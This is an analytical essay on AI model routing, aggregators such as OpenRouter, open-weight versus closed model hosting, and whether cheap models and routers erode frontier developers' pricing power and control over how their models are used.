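# Whether model routing and cheap open models weaken frontier AI developers' leverage

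## The companies between a user and a model

In model routing, software chooses which artificial intelligence model answers each request. A business that uses it does not commit to one supplier. It builds its product on a single connection that can send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The largest marketplace of this kind is OpenRouter. OpenRouter (2026) reported traffic of more than ten trillion tokens a day in the August post that announced its sale to the payments company Stripe. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. The traffic came from over 10 million developers and companies and went to more than 400 models.

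Many of those models cost nothing to download. The strongest are among the most expensive, and mostly come from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability available. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* says the worry for these companies is that routing turns models into "interchangeable commodities". A seller of interchangeable goods has little leverage, or ability to set terms that others must accept. Whether that is happening to frontier developers depends a good deal on what each company between the user and the model can do to a request.

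### Six layers

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs the processors that train and run models | Nvidia, Cerebras |
| Cloud | Rents out computing power in its data centers | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud |
| Developer | Trains models | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek |
| Host | Runs a model on its own or rented chips and sells access | Together AI, DeepInfra, the three clouds |
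| Aggregator | Offers many models and hosts through one interface and one bill | OpenRouter |
| Application | Puts the model to work for a person | Cursor, Claude Code, Duck.ai |

The three middle rows follow *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economic study of this market by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). The study's term for hosts is "inference providers", where inference means running a trained model. A company can occupy several rows. Google trains models and hosts them in its own cloud. Amazon rents out computing, hosts other companies' models and supplies chips that Anthropic uses for training. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models both directly and through the big clouds, and it makes an application, Claude Code, that competes with some of its customers.

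A router is a piece of software. OpenRouter runs one for its customers, but a firm can also run its own with a package such as LiteLLM's *Router* and deal with each host directly.

### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them, according to SemiAnalysis. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. It is closed if the developer doesn't publish the file and customers can reach the model only through the developer or hosts it has licensed.

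Any company with enough chips can therefore sell access to an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of that year, most of them serving open-weight models; some models had more than twenty hosts. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page listed 17 hosts for the August version of V4 Pro, including DeepSeek itself, at prices from $1.74 to $5.94 per million output tokens. Hosts also compete on speed and reliability. Some run compressed copies of a model to save memory, which can make the answers worse, so the same model can perform differently from one host to another.

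Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, in September 2026. OpenRouter's *Anthropic* (2026) lists four hosts for it: Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Other companies cannot undercut them because they do not have the model's weights.

The four also do not undercut one another, and the contracts on Amazon's model service, Bedrock, help explain why. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon sells the open-weight Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained, while Anthropic sells Claude. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon signs Anthropic's terms and pays rates that Anthropic publishes and can change on 30 days' notice. Amazon supplies the machines and the storefront. Microsoft's and Google's arrangements may differ in detail, but the identical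 prices suggest that they are similar on this point.

One developer can release both open and closed models. OpenAI's best models are closed, but it has published gpt-oss-120b under a license that allows "anyone to use, modify, and deploy" it, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-120b* page. Microsoft sells that model directly, as Amazon sells Qwen.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a small firm sells a coding assistant, and one of its users asks why a script keeps failing. The assistant combines the question with the script and some standing instructions into 10,000 tokens of input, and the answer will take 1,000 tokens of output.

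Hosts meter input and output tokens separately and charge more for output, since a model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its answer a token at a time. Many also bill for the "reasoning" tokens a model produces before it answers, and steeply discount input that they have recently processed and cached. At list price, with no discount, this request costs 15 cents on Fable 5.1, whichever host handles it. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same token counts cost between roughly half a cent and two and a half cents, depending on the host. The comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently and these two differ in capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 52% and the DeepSeek model at 14%, both at their maximum settings.

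**The application company** comes first, and it is usually the only company in the chain that can identify the user, through an email address and a payment card. It sees the whole exchange. It also sets the user's price, often a flat monthly fee, and can refuse to serve the user for its own reasons.

**The aggregator** receives the request next. Its router picks a host based on measured price, speed and reliability, within any limits the application has set. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* guide describes two such limits, a price cap and a filter that excludes hosts that store data. OpenRouter charges the hosts' prices without a markup and takes a fee when customers buy credit. The fee was 5.5% when Demirer and colleagues described it, which is less than a cent on a 15-cent request.

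The content passes through OpenRouter's systems, but OpenRouter does not keep it by default. It scans every request for child sexual abuse material, sorts a small anonymous sample by topic for its public rankings, and records data such as length and delay. It knows little about the user. If the application attaches a code for each of its users, OpenRouter uses the code to create a scrambled identifier, which it passes to hosts that require one. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* guide warns that if an application doesn't attach these codes, all its users look like one customer to the hosts, and a block triggered by one user can affect all of them.

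OpenRouter can also block any input it judges objectionable, and it can cut off a customer when a model's provider asks it to. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) specify that each provider "retains sole control over access to its Model." For a closed model, that provider is the developer or a host acting on the developer's terms. For an open-weight model with 17 hosts, the clause can only sensibly mean that each host controls its own copy.

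**The host** is where the two kinds of model differ. With an open-weight model, the host sets the price, receives the prompt, decides how long to keep it and applies its own rules about misuse. Unless the developer is also the host, it plays no part in the request and need never learn of it. Even the host may be unable to read the prompt. DuckDuckGo anonymizes some requests from its chatbot, Duck.ai, and sends them to Tinfoil, which runs gpt-oss-120b inside a sealed computing environment that Tinfoil itself cannot see into. OpenAI, which trained the model, cannot see what these users do with it either.

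The developer of a closed model keeps some control over its use even when another company hosts it. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock bind the customer to Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported countries, let Anthropic ask for proof of the customer's identity and purpose, and let it suspend access. For earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts stayed inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this changed in June, when customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been as "the neutral place between companies and model providers". Anthropic's *Covered Models* page states that "these policies follow the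 model", meaning that the rule applies on every host.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, software grades requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs more checks, block the code that identifies a single user, or cut off the whole organization if risky requests continue for a stated period (usually seven days) after a warning. Because blocking a code doesn't stop the person from returning under a new one, OpenAI asks application developers to keep blocked people from opening new accounts.

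The answer then travels back the same way. If a host fails, OpenRouter's router tries another. **The chip maker** and **the cloud**, when the cloud only rents out machines, don't handle or judge individual requests, but they affect what a request costs and could refuse to supply a host.

### Two kinds of leverage

A developer's leverage takes two forms. Pricing power is the ability to set a price that buyers must accept because they have no good substitute. Control over use is the ability to decide who may use a model, for what, and under what monitoring, and to revoke access. A developer can have one without the other, though people who argue about routing often conflate them.

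If an open-weight model caught up with Fable 5.1 on most of what customers want, and Anthropic had to cut its output price from $50 to $6 to keep them, Anthropic would lose most of its pricing power. Its control over how Fable is used would not change. The same four hosts would sell the model, every customer would still sign the usage policy, and Anthropic could still switch the model off.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. Customers began to get Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The episode shows that a closed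 model can be shut off across every host, regardless of price, although it isn't an example of a developer getting its way, because the government made the decision and Anthropic objected. DeepSeek V4 Pro can't be shut off this way, because someone would have to stop 17 hosts and then find every private copy.

A developer can also give up some control without lowering its prices. Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and wrote that it posed real risks to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed a system meant to spot misuse across many requests without keeping customers' data. Anthropic later announced, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that customers can store the monitoring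 logs in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review whatever the automated system flags. It gave up custody of the logs but kept the automated monitoring, the usage policy and the power to suspend, and API prices did not change. Anthropic credits the redesign to talks with more than 100 customers and does not mention OpenAI, so we can only guess how much the competition mattered.

No contract extends a developer's control over use beyond its own model, so a person whom Anthropic refuses can ask a different model.

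Some people expect routers and cheap open-weight models to take leverage away from frontier developers, because a buyer who can switch models by changing a line of code has no reason to accept any developer's terms. Others expect developers to keep their leverage. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Axios that customers want options and will not necessarily stop using commercial models, and Matan Grinberg, who runs the routing company Factory AI, argued that routers put developers' models "in front of more users and more workloads". The leverage could also move to another layer, either to the aggregators that direct the traffic or to the clouds and chip makers that everyone needs. These outcomes can partly overlap. For example, developers could lose pricing power to their customers, with no other layer gaining much, and still decide who may use the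 most capable models.

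## How a router chooses a model, and what that does to prices

A router weighs how good each model's answer is likely to be against what the answer will cost. Researchers usually write this as an optimization. For each request, the router picks the model with the highest score, where

score = expected quality − λ × expected cost

and λ (lambda) is a weight that the buyer sets. At λ = 0 the router ignores price. As λ rises, it accepts worse answers to save money.

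Suppose the coding assistant's request would cost 15 cents on Fable 5.1 and 2 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose also that the router estimates a 95% chance that Fable will fix the script and a 90% chance that DeepSeek will (both percentages are invented). The extra five percentage points cost 13 cents, so Fable is the better choice only if a working script is worth more than $2.60 to the buyer (13 cents divided by 0.05). If quality is measured as the chance of success, λ is one divided by the value of a working script to the buyer.

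OpenRouter's automatic router lets customers set the balance on a scale from 0 to 10. According to 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a July 2026 article relaying reporting by The Information, the router chose Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time.

The router has to guess the quality and cost of each model's answer before any model has responded. Even cost is uncertain, because a model with a low price per token can write so much that it ends up more expensive. The choice of router also depends on how much weight cost gets relative to quality. *LLMRouter* (2026) compared eleven routers, and the one that did best on general language tasks when only quality counted came tenth when cost counted most.

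### Rules, predictors and cascades

The simplest routers follow fixed rules, such as sending short questions to a small model and long ones to a large model. Rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but length can be a poor guide to difficulty. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared the company's rule-based router with one that goes by a request's meaning, using three Gemini models at different prices. When both routers saved about 58%, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based one got 71. The rule-based router did not do significantly better than a control that spent the same amount but shuffled which request went to which model.

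Other routers use a trained predictor. RouteLLM, which Ong and colleagues released in 2024, learned from people's choices between two models' answers, and chose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper open-weight Mixtral-8x7B. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that its savings varied a lot by test. On MT Bench, a set of chat questions, the best router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 and kept about 95% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87%. RouteLLM's predictors also worked on new pairs of models without retraining, though less well when the new pair had different strengths from the old one.

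*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive router for agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling other software. At each step, a very small language model reads the request and the list of available tools, then estimates the chance that each of eight candidate models will make the right tool call. The router drops the models whose chances fall below a threshold and picks the one remaining that has been cheapest in practice, taking into account how many tokens each tends to use. If no model looks likely to succeed, the router returns the request to the agent. Routing takes less than 17 milliseconds.

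On test questions that the predictor had not seen, this router got 78.3% right, against 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, and cost 59% less. That saving assumes that the 9% of requests the router handed back cost nothing. If GPT-5.3-chat had answered them at its average cost, the saving would have been about 50%. The router could beat every model it used because the models failed on different questions. All eight models were right on the same 27% of questions, all eight were wrong on another 14%, and the choice of model mattered for the remaining 59%.

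A cascade sends each request to a cheap model, checks the answer, and tries a more expensive model if the answer looks bad, so it doesn't need to predict which model will suffice. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, is a well-known early example. If the cheap model costs c, the expensive one costs C, and a share e of requests escalates, the average cost is c + eC, plus the cost of checking. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one and checking is free, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of requests escalate.

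A cascade's check can pass a fluent wrong answer, and a user whose request escalates has to wait for two models. Agarwal and colleagues ruled out cascades for agents because the router acts at every step and has only milliseconds to decide. An agent's mistakes can also be hard to undo. In one of their examples, an agent that should buy 150 shares orders 1,500.

### How much routers save

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers from several research groups on the same questions. Its cost comparison used 13 leading models of 2025 from eight companies and 12,446 prompts from ten test sets, leaving out sets that had become too easy. The study recorded whether each model's answer was right and what it cost, then used those records to calculate how accurate and expensive each router's choices would have been.

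GPT-5 was the most accurate single model. The best routing methods matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost or, when cost was ignored, beat its accuracy by up to 4%. Avengers-Pro, the strongest performer overall, uses a fairly simple method of sorting requests into clusters of similar questions. Other routers did worse than using GPT-5 alone. FrugalGPT's cascade struggled to save money without losing accuracy, and OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5. OpenRouter chose from its own list of models, which the researchers couldn't change, so its score reflects the list as well as the router.

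Much larger savings are possible in principle. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router with perfect hindsight would match the best single model's quality at 85% lower cost. That estimate is only loosely comparable with the 31.7% figure because it uses different models and questions. But Li and colleagues also found a wide gap between real and perfect routers. Routers do badly when only a few models can answer a question. In a separate test with 20 small models, two of the best routers found a right answer only about 24% of the time on questions that at most three models could answer.

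Companies that sell routers have published their own results for newer models. Cloudflare's router scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). LiteLLM reports that its router solved 16 of 21 command-line tasks, the same number as Claude Opus 5 alone, for $14.34 instead of $19.74. Ramp advertises an average saving of 40%, but the data behind the chart on its page end at 30%. According to 潘, Shriyash Upadhyay, who founded the routing company Martian, has warned that routers with impressive benchmark scores don't always perform as well in practice.

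Switching models is a particular problem in long agent sessions, because the new model has to read the whole session from the start and the router loses the discount on cached input. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that the largest reported savings generally come from runs of only 4 to 12 steps, while coding agents run much longer and keep rereading a growing transcript. A router can avoid the problem by choosing a model once per task. Agarwal and colleagues tested that on their own tasks and found that choosing afresh at every turn still worked better, even with the discounts counted. Which approach works better probably depends on how long the session is.

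A reasonable guess is that a good router cuts costs by about a third on mixed work with no loss of quality. Buyers can save much more if they accept worse answers, or if their tasks are narrow enough for a predictor to learn them well.

### Choosing the host

Once the router has picked an open-weight model, it then picks a host. By default, OpenRouter prefers hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds, and chooses at random among the cheapest of those, with odds that fall with the square of the price. A host that charges $1 is nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. This gives hosts a strong reason to undercut each other.

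*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cheapest host is a safe choice. For six open-weight models, each offered by several hosts, the researchers sent every host the same questions through an aggregator, with automatic switching between hosts turned off. The questions covered math, extracting information and classifying text, and larger tests covered math, general knowledge and coding. The researchers repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days later.

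For the same model and task, hosts' prices differed by up to 8.8 times and their response times by up to 68 times. On easy tasks, the hosts were usually about equally accurate. On math, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven hosts, though the test used a small number of questions. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not predict accuracy. One host of the Llama model was nearly normal on general knowledge but very poor at multi-step reasoning, so a single quality score for each host would have hidden the problem.

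The cheapest host was more than five points less accurate than the most accurate host in 28% of the combinations of model and task. The most expensive host fell that far short in 17%. Choosing the cheapest host that was within five points of the best and available more than 90% of the time saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive host, though few cost-conscious buyers would be using that one. The slowest responses from the cheapest adequate host also typically took 7.8 times as long as those from the fastest host.

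The right choice also changed in 4 of 17 combinations after 13 days, mostly because hosts had recovered from problems, limited their traffic or left the market. He and colleagues therefore built a router that keeps testing hosts and gives a cheap one real traffic only after it has passed. In a 36-hour trial with twelve hosts of Llama 3.3 70B, the router moved most traffic from a host charging $1.04 per million tokens to one charging $0.21. It cut costs by 57%, even after counting the cost of testing, and 88.3% of the answers were right. All the measurements went through one aggregator from one location, so they can't show whether a bad result came from a compressed model, a software fault or the aggregator itself.

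The hosts of a closed model such as Fable 5.1 all charge the same price, so a router can choose between them only on speed or reliability. Competition between hosts lowers the price of the alternatives to a frontier model, but not the price of the frontier model itself.

### Routers that developers run themselves

A neutral router belongs to a company with no models of its own to favor, and it can send a request to any developer's model. Developers also run routers over their own models. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred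 and whether the answers were correct. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models.

A developer's own router can use the same methods as a neutral router, but the developer keeps the savings. When ChatGPT sends a question to the expensive model, OpenAI bears the extra cost if the user pays a flat monthly fee or nothing.

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) models routing as a game. A developer chooses between a standard model and a reasoning model to keep its own costs down, and a user who gets a bad answer can try again or give up. Suppose the standard model costs the developer 1 cent per try, takes 10 seconds and succeeds half the time, while the reasoning model costs 5 cents, takes 15 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. A user who keeps trying until something works will prefer the reasoning model, because the average wait is about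 17 seconds instead of 20. The developer prefers the standard model, which costs it 2 cents per success instead of about 5.6. Mahmood shows that if users are willing to wait for either model, the developer does best with whichever costs it less per success. If losing a user costs the developer little, it can even gain by slowing its models to discourage use. Cascades are rarely the developer's best policy in this game.

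OpenAI has since cut back its router. In December 2025 it made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasized that people expect fast answers. Both explanations could be true. In August 2026, OpenAI made a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for the same users. A "Think" button makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

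A developer's own router sends easy requests to the developer's small model instead of a rival's. Neutral routers sometimes keep requests with the same developer too. 潘 writes that, according to Palantir, its routing tool cut the computing cost of one task by 97% by moving it from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Nano, both OpenAI models. OpenAI presumably lost most of its revenue from that task, but no other developer gained the customer.

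### What routing does to a frontier developer's price

A hypothetical buyer has 100 tasks. A frontier model's advantage over an open-weight model is worth $0.01 on each of the 90 easy tasks and $2 on each of the 10 hard ones. The frontier model costs $0.20 more per task.

A buyer who must use one model for everything pays a $20 premium for the frontier model and gets $20.90 worth of better work, which is barely enough to make the deal worth taking. With a perfect router, the buyer sends only the hard tasks to the frontier model and gets $20 worth of better work for a $2 premium, so the developer loses 90% of its premium.

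That assumes the developer doesn't change its price. Each hard task is still worth $2 more on the frontier model, so the developer can raise its premium towards $2 per task and recover nearly all of the $20. It no longer earns anything from the easy tasks, but it also no longer pays for the computing they used.

The leader can sustain the price increase only if no rival is equally good at the hard tasks. If one is, the router sends those tasks to whichever model is cheaper, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of providing the service. A rival that is almost as good also limits what the leader can charge. If the leader's advantage over the open-weight model is worth $2 on a hard task and the rival's is worth $1.50, the leader can charge at most $0.50 more than the rival.

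Buyers who don't route are another obstacle to raising prices. They pay a $20 premium now and would leave if the premium rose to $2 per task, because they would pay it on easy tasks too. If all buyers are the same size and serving costs don't matter, raising a single public price to that level pays off only when more than about 53% of buyers use a router. A developer can partly avoid the problem by selling several models at different prices. If hard tasks use more tokens, it also earns more from them without changing any price.

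*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) presents a method sellers could use to set prices in a market like this. In its model, each seller sets a price knowing that users will respond by splitting their traffic among sellers according to price, delay, congestion and how much they value each LLM. Fitted to data from OpenRouter, the model explained about 90% of the variation in traffic. Guo and colleagues note that a seller can raise its price and still gain market share if its LLM improves enough. The paper doesn't show that frontier developers already price this way.

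### What routing errors cost

At the original premium of $0.20, sending an easy task to the frontier model wastes $0.19. Sending a hard task to the open-weight model saves $0.20 but loses $2 worth of quality, a net loss of $1.80. The second mistake is more than nine times as expensive, so it makes sense for a router to send a task to the frontier model even if there is only a 10% chance that the task is hard. At a premium of $1.90, that chance would need to be about 95%.

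Suppose a router correctly sends 8 of 10 hard tasks to the frontier model, but also sends it 9 of 90 easy ones by mistake.

| Buyer's approach | Premium per task | Tasks sent to frontier model | Value of better work | Total premium | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for everything | $0.20 | 100 | $20.90 | $20.00 | $0.90 |
| Perfect router | $0.20 | 10 | $20.00 | $2.00 | $18.00 |
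| Router with errors | $0.20 | 17 | $16.09 | $3.40 | $12.69 |
| Perfect router | $1.90 | 10 | $20.00 | $19.00 | $1.00 |
| Router with errors | $0.90 | 17 | $16.09 | $15.30 | $0.79 |

The router's errors cost this buyer $5.31, but routing is still far better than using the frontier model for everything. The errors also limit what the developer can charge. If the premium rose above about $0.95 per task, sending the 17 tasks to the frontier model would cost more than the improvement is worth, and the buyer would do better to stop using it. The developer can therefore collect about $16 in premiums from this buyer, compared with nearly $20 from a buyer whose router makes no mistakes. Better routers would help buyers if prices did not change, but a developer with no equal on the hard tasks could eventually benefit too.

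Buyers may also find the two kinds of error hard to compare. They can see on the bill that the premium fell from $20 to $3.40, but not the $4 worth of quality lost on the two hard tasks that went to the weaker model. A buyer who never checks those answers will think the router is doing better than it is.

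## The case that frontier developers are losing their leverage

In the example with 100 tasks, a developer that lost the easy work to a router could recover nearly all of its premium by charging more for the hard work. People who think frontier developers are losing their leverage doubt that this will last, because cheap models keep getting better at hard work too. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach) compares the developers to the big American steel companies of the 1960s. New "mini-mills" cost a fraction as much to build as a traditional plant, and they started with rebar, the least demanding product. The big companies gave up rebar and kept the products with better margins, which made sense at the time. The mini-mills then moved up to structural steel and sheet metal, and one of them, Nucor, became America's largest steelmaker.

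### Four premises

The argument's first premise is that most work doesn't need the best model. Tunguz (2026), in *Model Release Exhaustion*, estimates that the six models with most of the traffic on OpenRouter deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. The 77% is based on scores on Artificial Analysis's general index, so it doesn't mean that the six can do 77% of what Fable can. But cheap models are improving quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), its small model Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task.

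Switching is also easy, because nearly every developer and host accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as Dubach notes. Customers do switch. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three in five teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between June and July. It covers thousands of teams that each sent more than 10 million tokens through Vercel's aggregator in both months. Dubach's main exception is customers who have fine-tuned a closed model (trained it further on their own data), because they can't take the result to another supplier.

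The third premise is that open-weight models hold prices down. Hosts of the same open model undercut each other, and a developer whose closed model is no better at a task can't charge much more than they do.

Finally, buyers now pay attention to what they spend on AI. In the spring of 2026, big companies kept leaderboards of token use, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and other firms began to make cheaper models the default for all staff, a change that lets one manager move thousands of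 employees to a different model at once. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the economist Ara Kharazian found that frontier models' share of business tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% about a month later, though it was still higher than at the start of July.

### Why identical goods sell at cost

The third premise rests on the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand's 1883 argument that two sellers of the same product are enough to push its price down to cost. Suppose two hosts sell the same open-weight model, and each spends $1 to process a million tokens. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.99 and take all the customers. The first host then does best by charging $1.98, and so on until both charge $1, because at any lower price they would lose money on every sale.

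That $1 is the marginal cost, the cost of processing one more batch of tokens, so a price of $1 leaves nothing to pay for training. A host that downloaded the model for free has no training costs to recover, but a frontier developer has enormous ones. Dubach quotes David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs almost always see "prices competed down to marginal cost, like airlines". Dubach applies this to models, though Cahn was writing about companies that rent out chips and made an exception for monopolies and oligopolies.

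The market for AI models meets some of the conditions for Bertrand's result better than others. The products have to be identical. Hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly identical products, although their prices for DeepSeek V4 Pro still differ by a factor of three. A frontier model and an open-weight model are interchangeable only on tasks that both do well. Buyers also have to see the prices and be free to switch, which is mostly true for anyone who uses an aggregator.

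Competition pushes prices down to cost only if each seller can serve the whole market, which is doubtful while chips are scarce. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting the chips that run AI models rose in 2026 while token prices fell. If the cheapest host runs out of chips, its rivals can charge more than cost to the customers it turns away.

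The sellers also need equal costs. If processing a million tokens costs one seller 50 cents and the others $1, that seller can charge 99 cents and keep the difference. The low-cost seller might be a frontier developer. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

The sellers also have to be willing to undercut each other. When there are only a few sellers and their prices are public, each may see no point in cutting prices because it expects its rivals to match the cut immediately. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their newest top models, down from $10 and $50 for the previous versions. Identical prices could result from fierce competition or from both companies avoiding a price war.

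### Who makes the argument

Most of the people who make this argument would gain if customers believed it. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, asks in *A Change in AI Strategy* whether AI models "have just reached commodity status". Start-ups that build on AI models generally benefit when models get cheaper. Joseph Perla told Axios that people are moving to TrustedRouter, the routing company he founded, "because they don't like what Anthropic is becoming". If he is right, some customers are leaving over a developer's conduct as well as its prices. Palantir hosted a boot camp on keeping company knowledge away from frontier developers, and it sells software that sits between its customers and the models.

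Buyers also have an interest in making this case, because saying it in public can help them negotiate with developers. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Kharazian's data are more useful than any of these opinions because they come from what businesses paid, but Ramp has an interest too, since it sells a router.

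### Bridgewater's test

Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, wanted a model that could pick out what its investors should read. Its paper *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes a test on six tasks, including judging whether a news story matters to a professional investor, judging whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. An answer counted as correct if it matched the judgment of Bridgewater's own investors.

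With simple prompts, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about half the time. When Bridgewater's experts wrote detailed instructions, accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best frontier model reached 78.2%. That model was GPT-5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that initially got only 44.8% right. They first bought labeled examples from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong. So they trained a model on those examples, looked for cases where its answer still differed from the label, and had experts check only those. The final model got 84.7% right on documents it hadn't seen in training, and it cost about a fourteenth as much per task to run.

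This goes further than the premise that cheap models are good enough, because on these tasks a buyer with its own data built something better than any frontier model it tested. Bridgewater's explanation is that its experts could not put all their judgment into a prompt, but a model could learn it from examples. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can also move it between hosts, so Dubach's exception about switching does not apply to it. The firm would have trouble fine-tuning OpenAI's closed models, because OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers.

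The saving covers only the cost of running the model, not the experts' time, the researchers' salaries or the training runs. If a frontier model cost 14 cents per document, the custom model cost 1 cent, and the project cost $500,000 (all invented figures), the firm would need to process about 3.8 million documents to break even. Bridgewater also wrote and graded the test itself, and Thinking Machines Lab, which published the paper jointly, sells the training service that the researchers used. The result is good evidence that a firm with a large, steady stream of narrow work can do that work without a frontier developer, but it provides little evidence about long, open-ended tasks.

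### Market concentration

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) for AI models fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026. The HHI measures market concentration by adding up the squares of sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with five equal sellers scores 2,000.

OpenAI's estimated share fell from 65% to 34%, which by itself would have lowered the index by 3,069 points (65² − 34²). The index fell by less, 2,472 points, because the other sellers' contribution rose, partly through DeepSeek's growth from nothing to 13%. The market went from one dominant company to several large ones, and the top four still had 81% of it.

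The market shares are rough because Du had no sales data and estimated them from proxies. The price data are a snapshot of 318 models on OpenRouter and 62 older prices that Du compiled by hand. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" because its HHI of 2,086 is below 2,500, but the US antitrust agencies lowered their cutoff for "highly concentrated" to 1,800 in 2023, and the market is still above that.

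The index is also an indirect measure of pricing power. In Bertrand's example, two equal sellers have an HHI of 5,000 and no pricing power. Du's findings on prices are more relevant. The price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years and that of the middle class about every 1.5 years, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. Du sorted models into these classes partly by price, though, so a top model that became cheap could drop out of the flagship group and make flagship prices look more stable than they were.

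### The 2026 price cuts

On July 30, about five weeks after first announcing Luna, OpenAI lowered the model's input price from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens and its output price from $6 to $1.20. OpenAI announced this as an 80% cut, though Tunguz writes that it was "more than 80%". The next version, GPT-6 Luna, costs even less.

| Model | June 2026, input / output | November 2026, input / output | Change in output price |
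|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | −92% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | −67% |
| OpenAI's top model (Sol, then Astra) | $5 / $30 | $8 / $40 | +33% |
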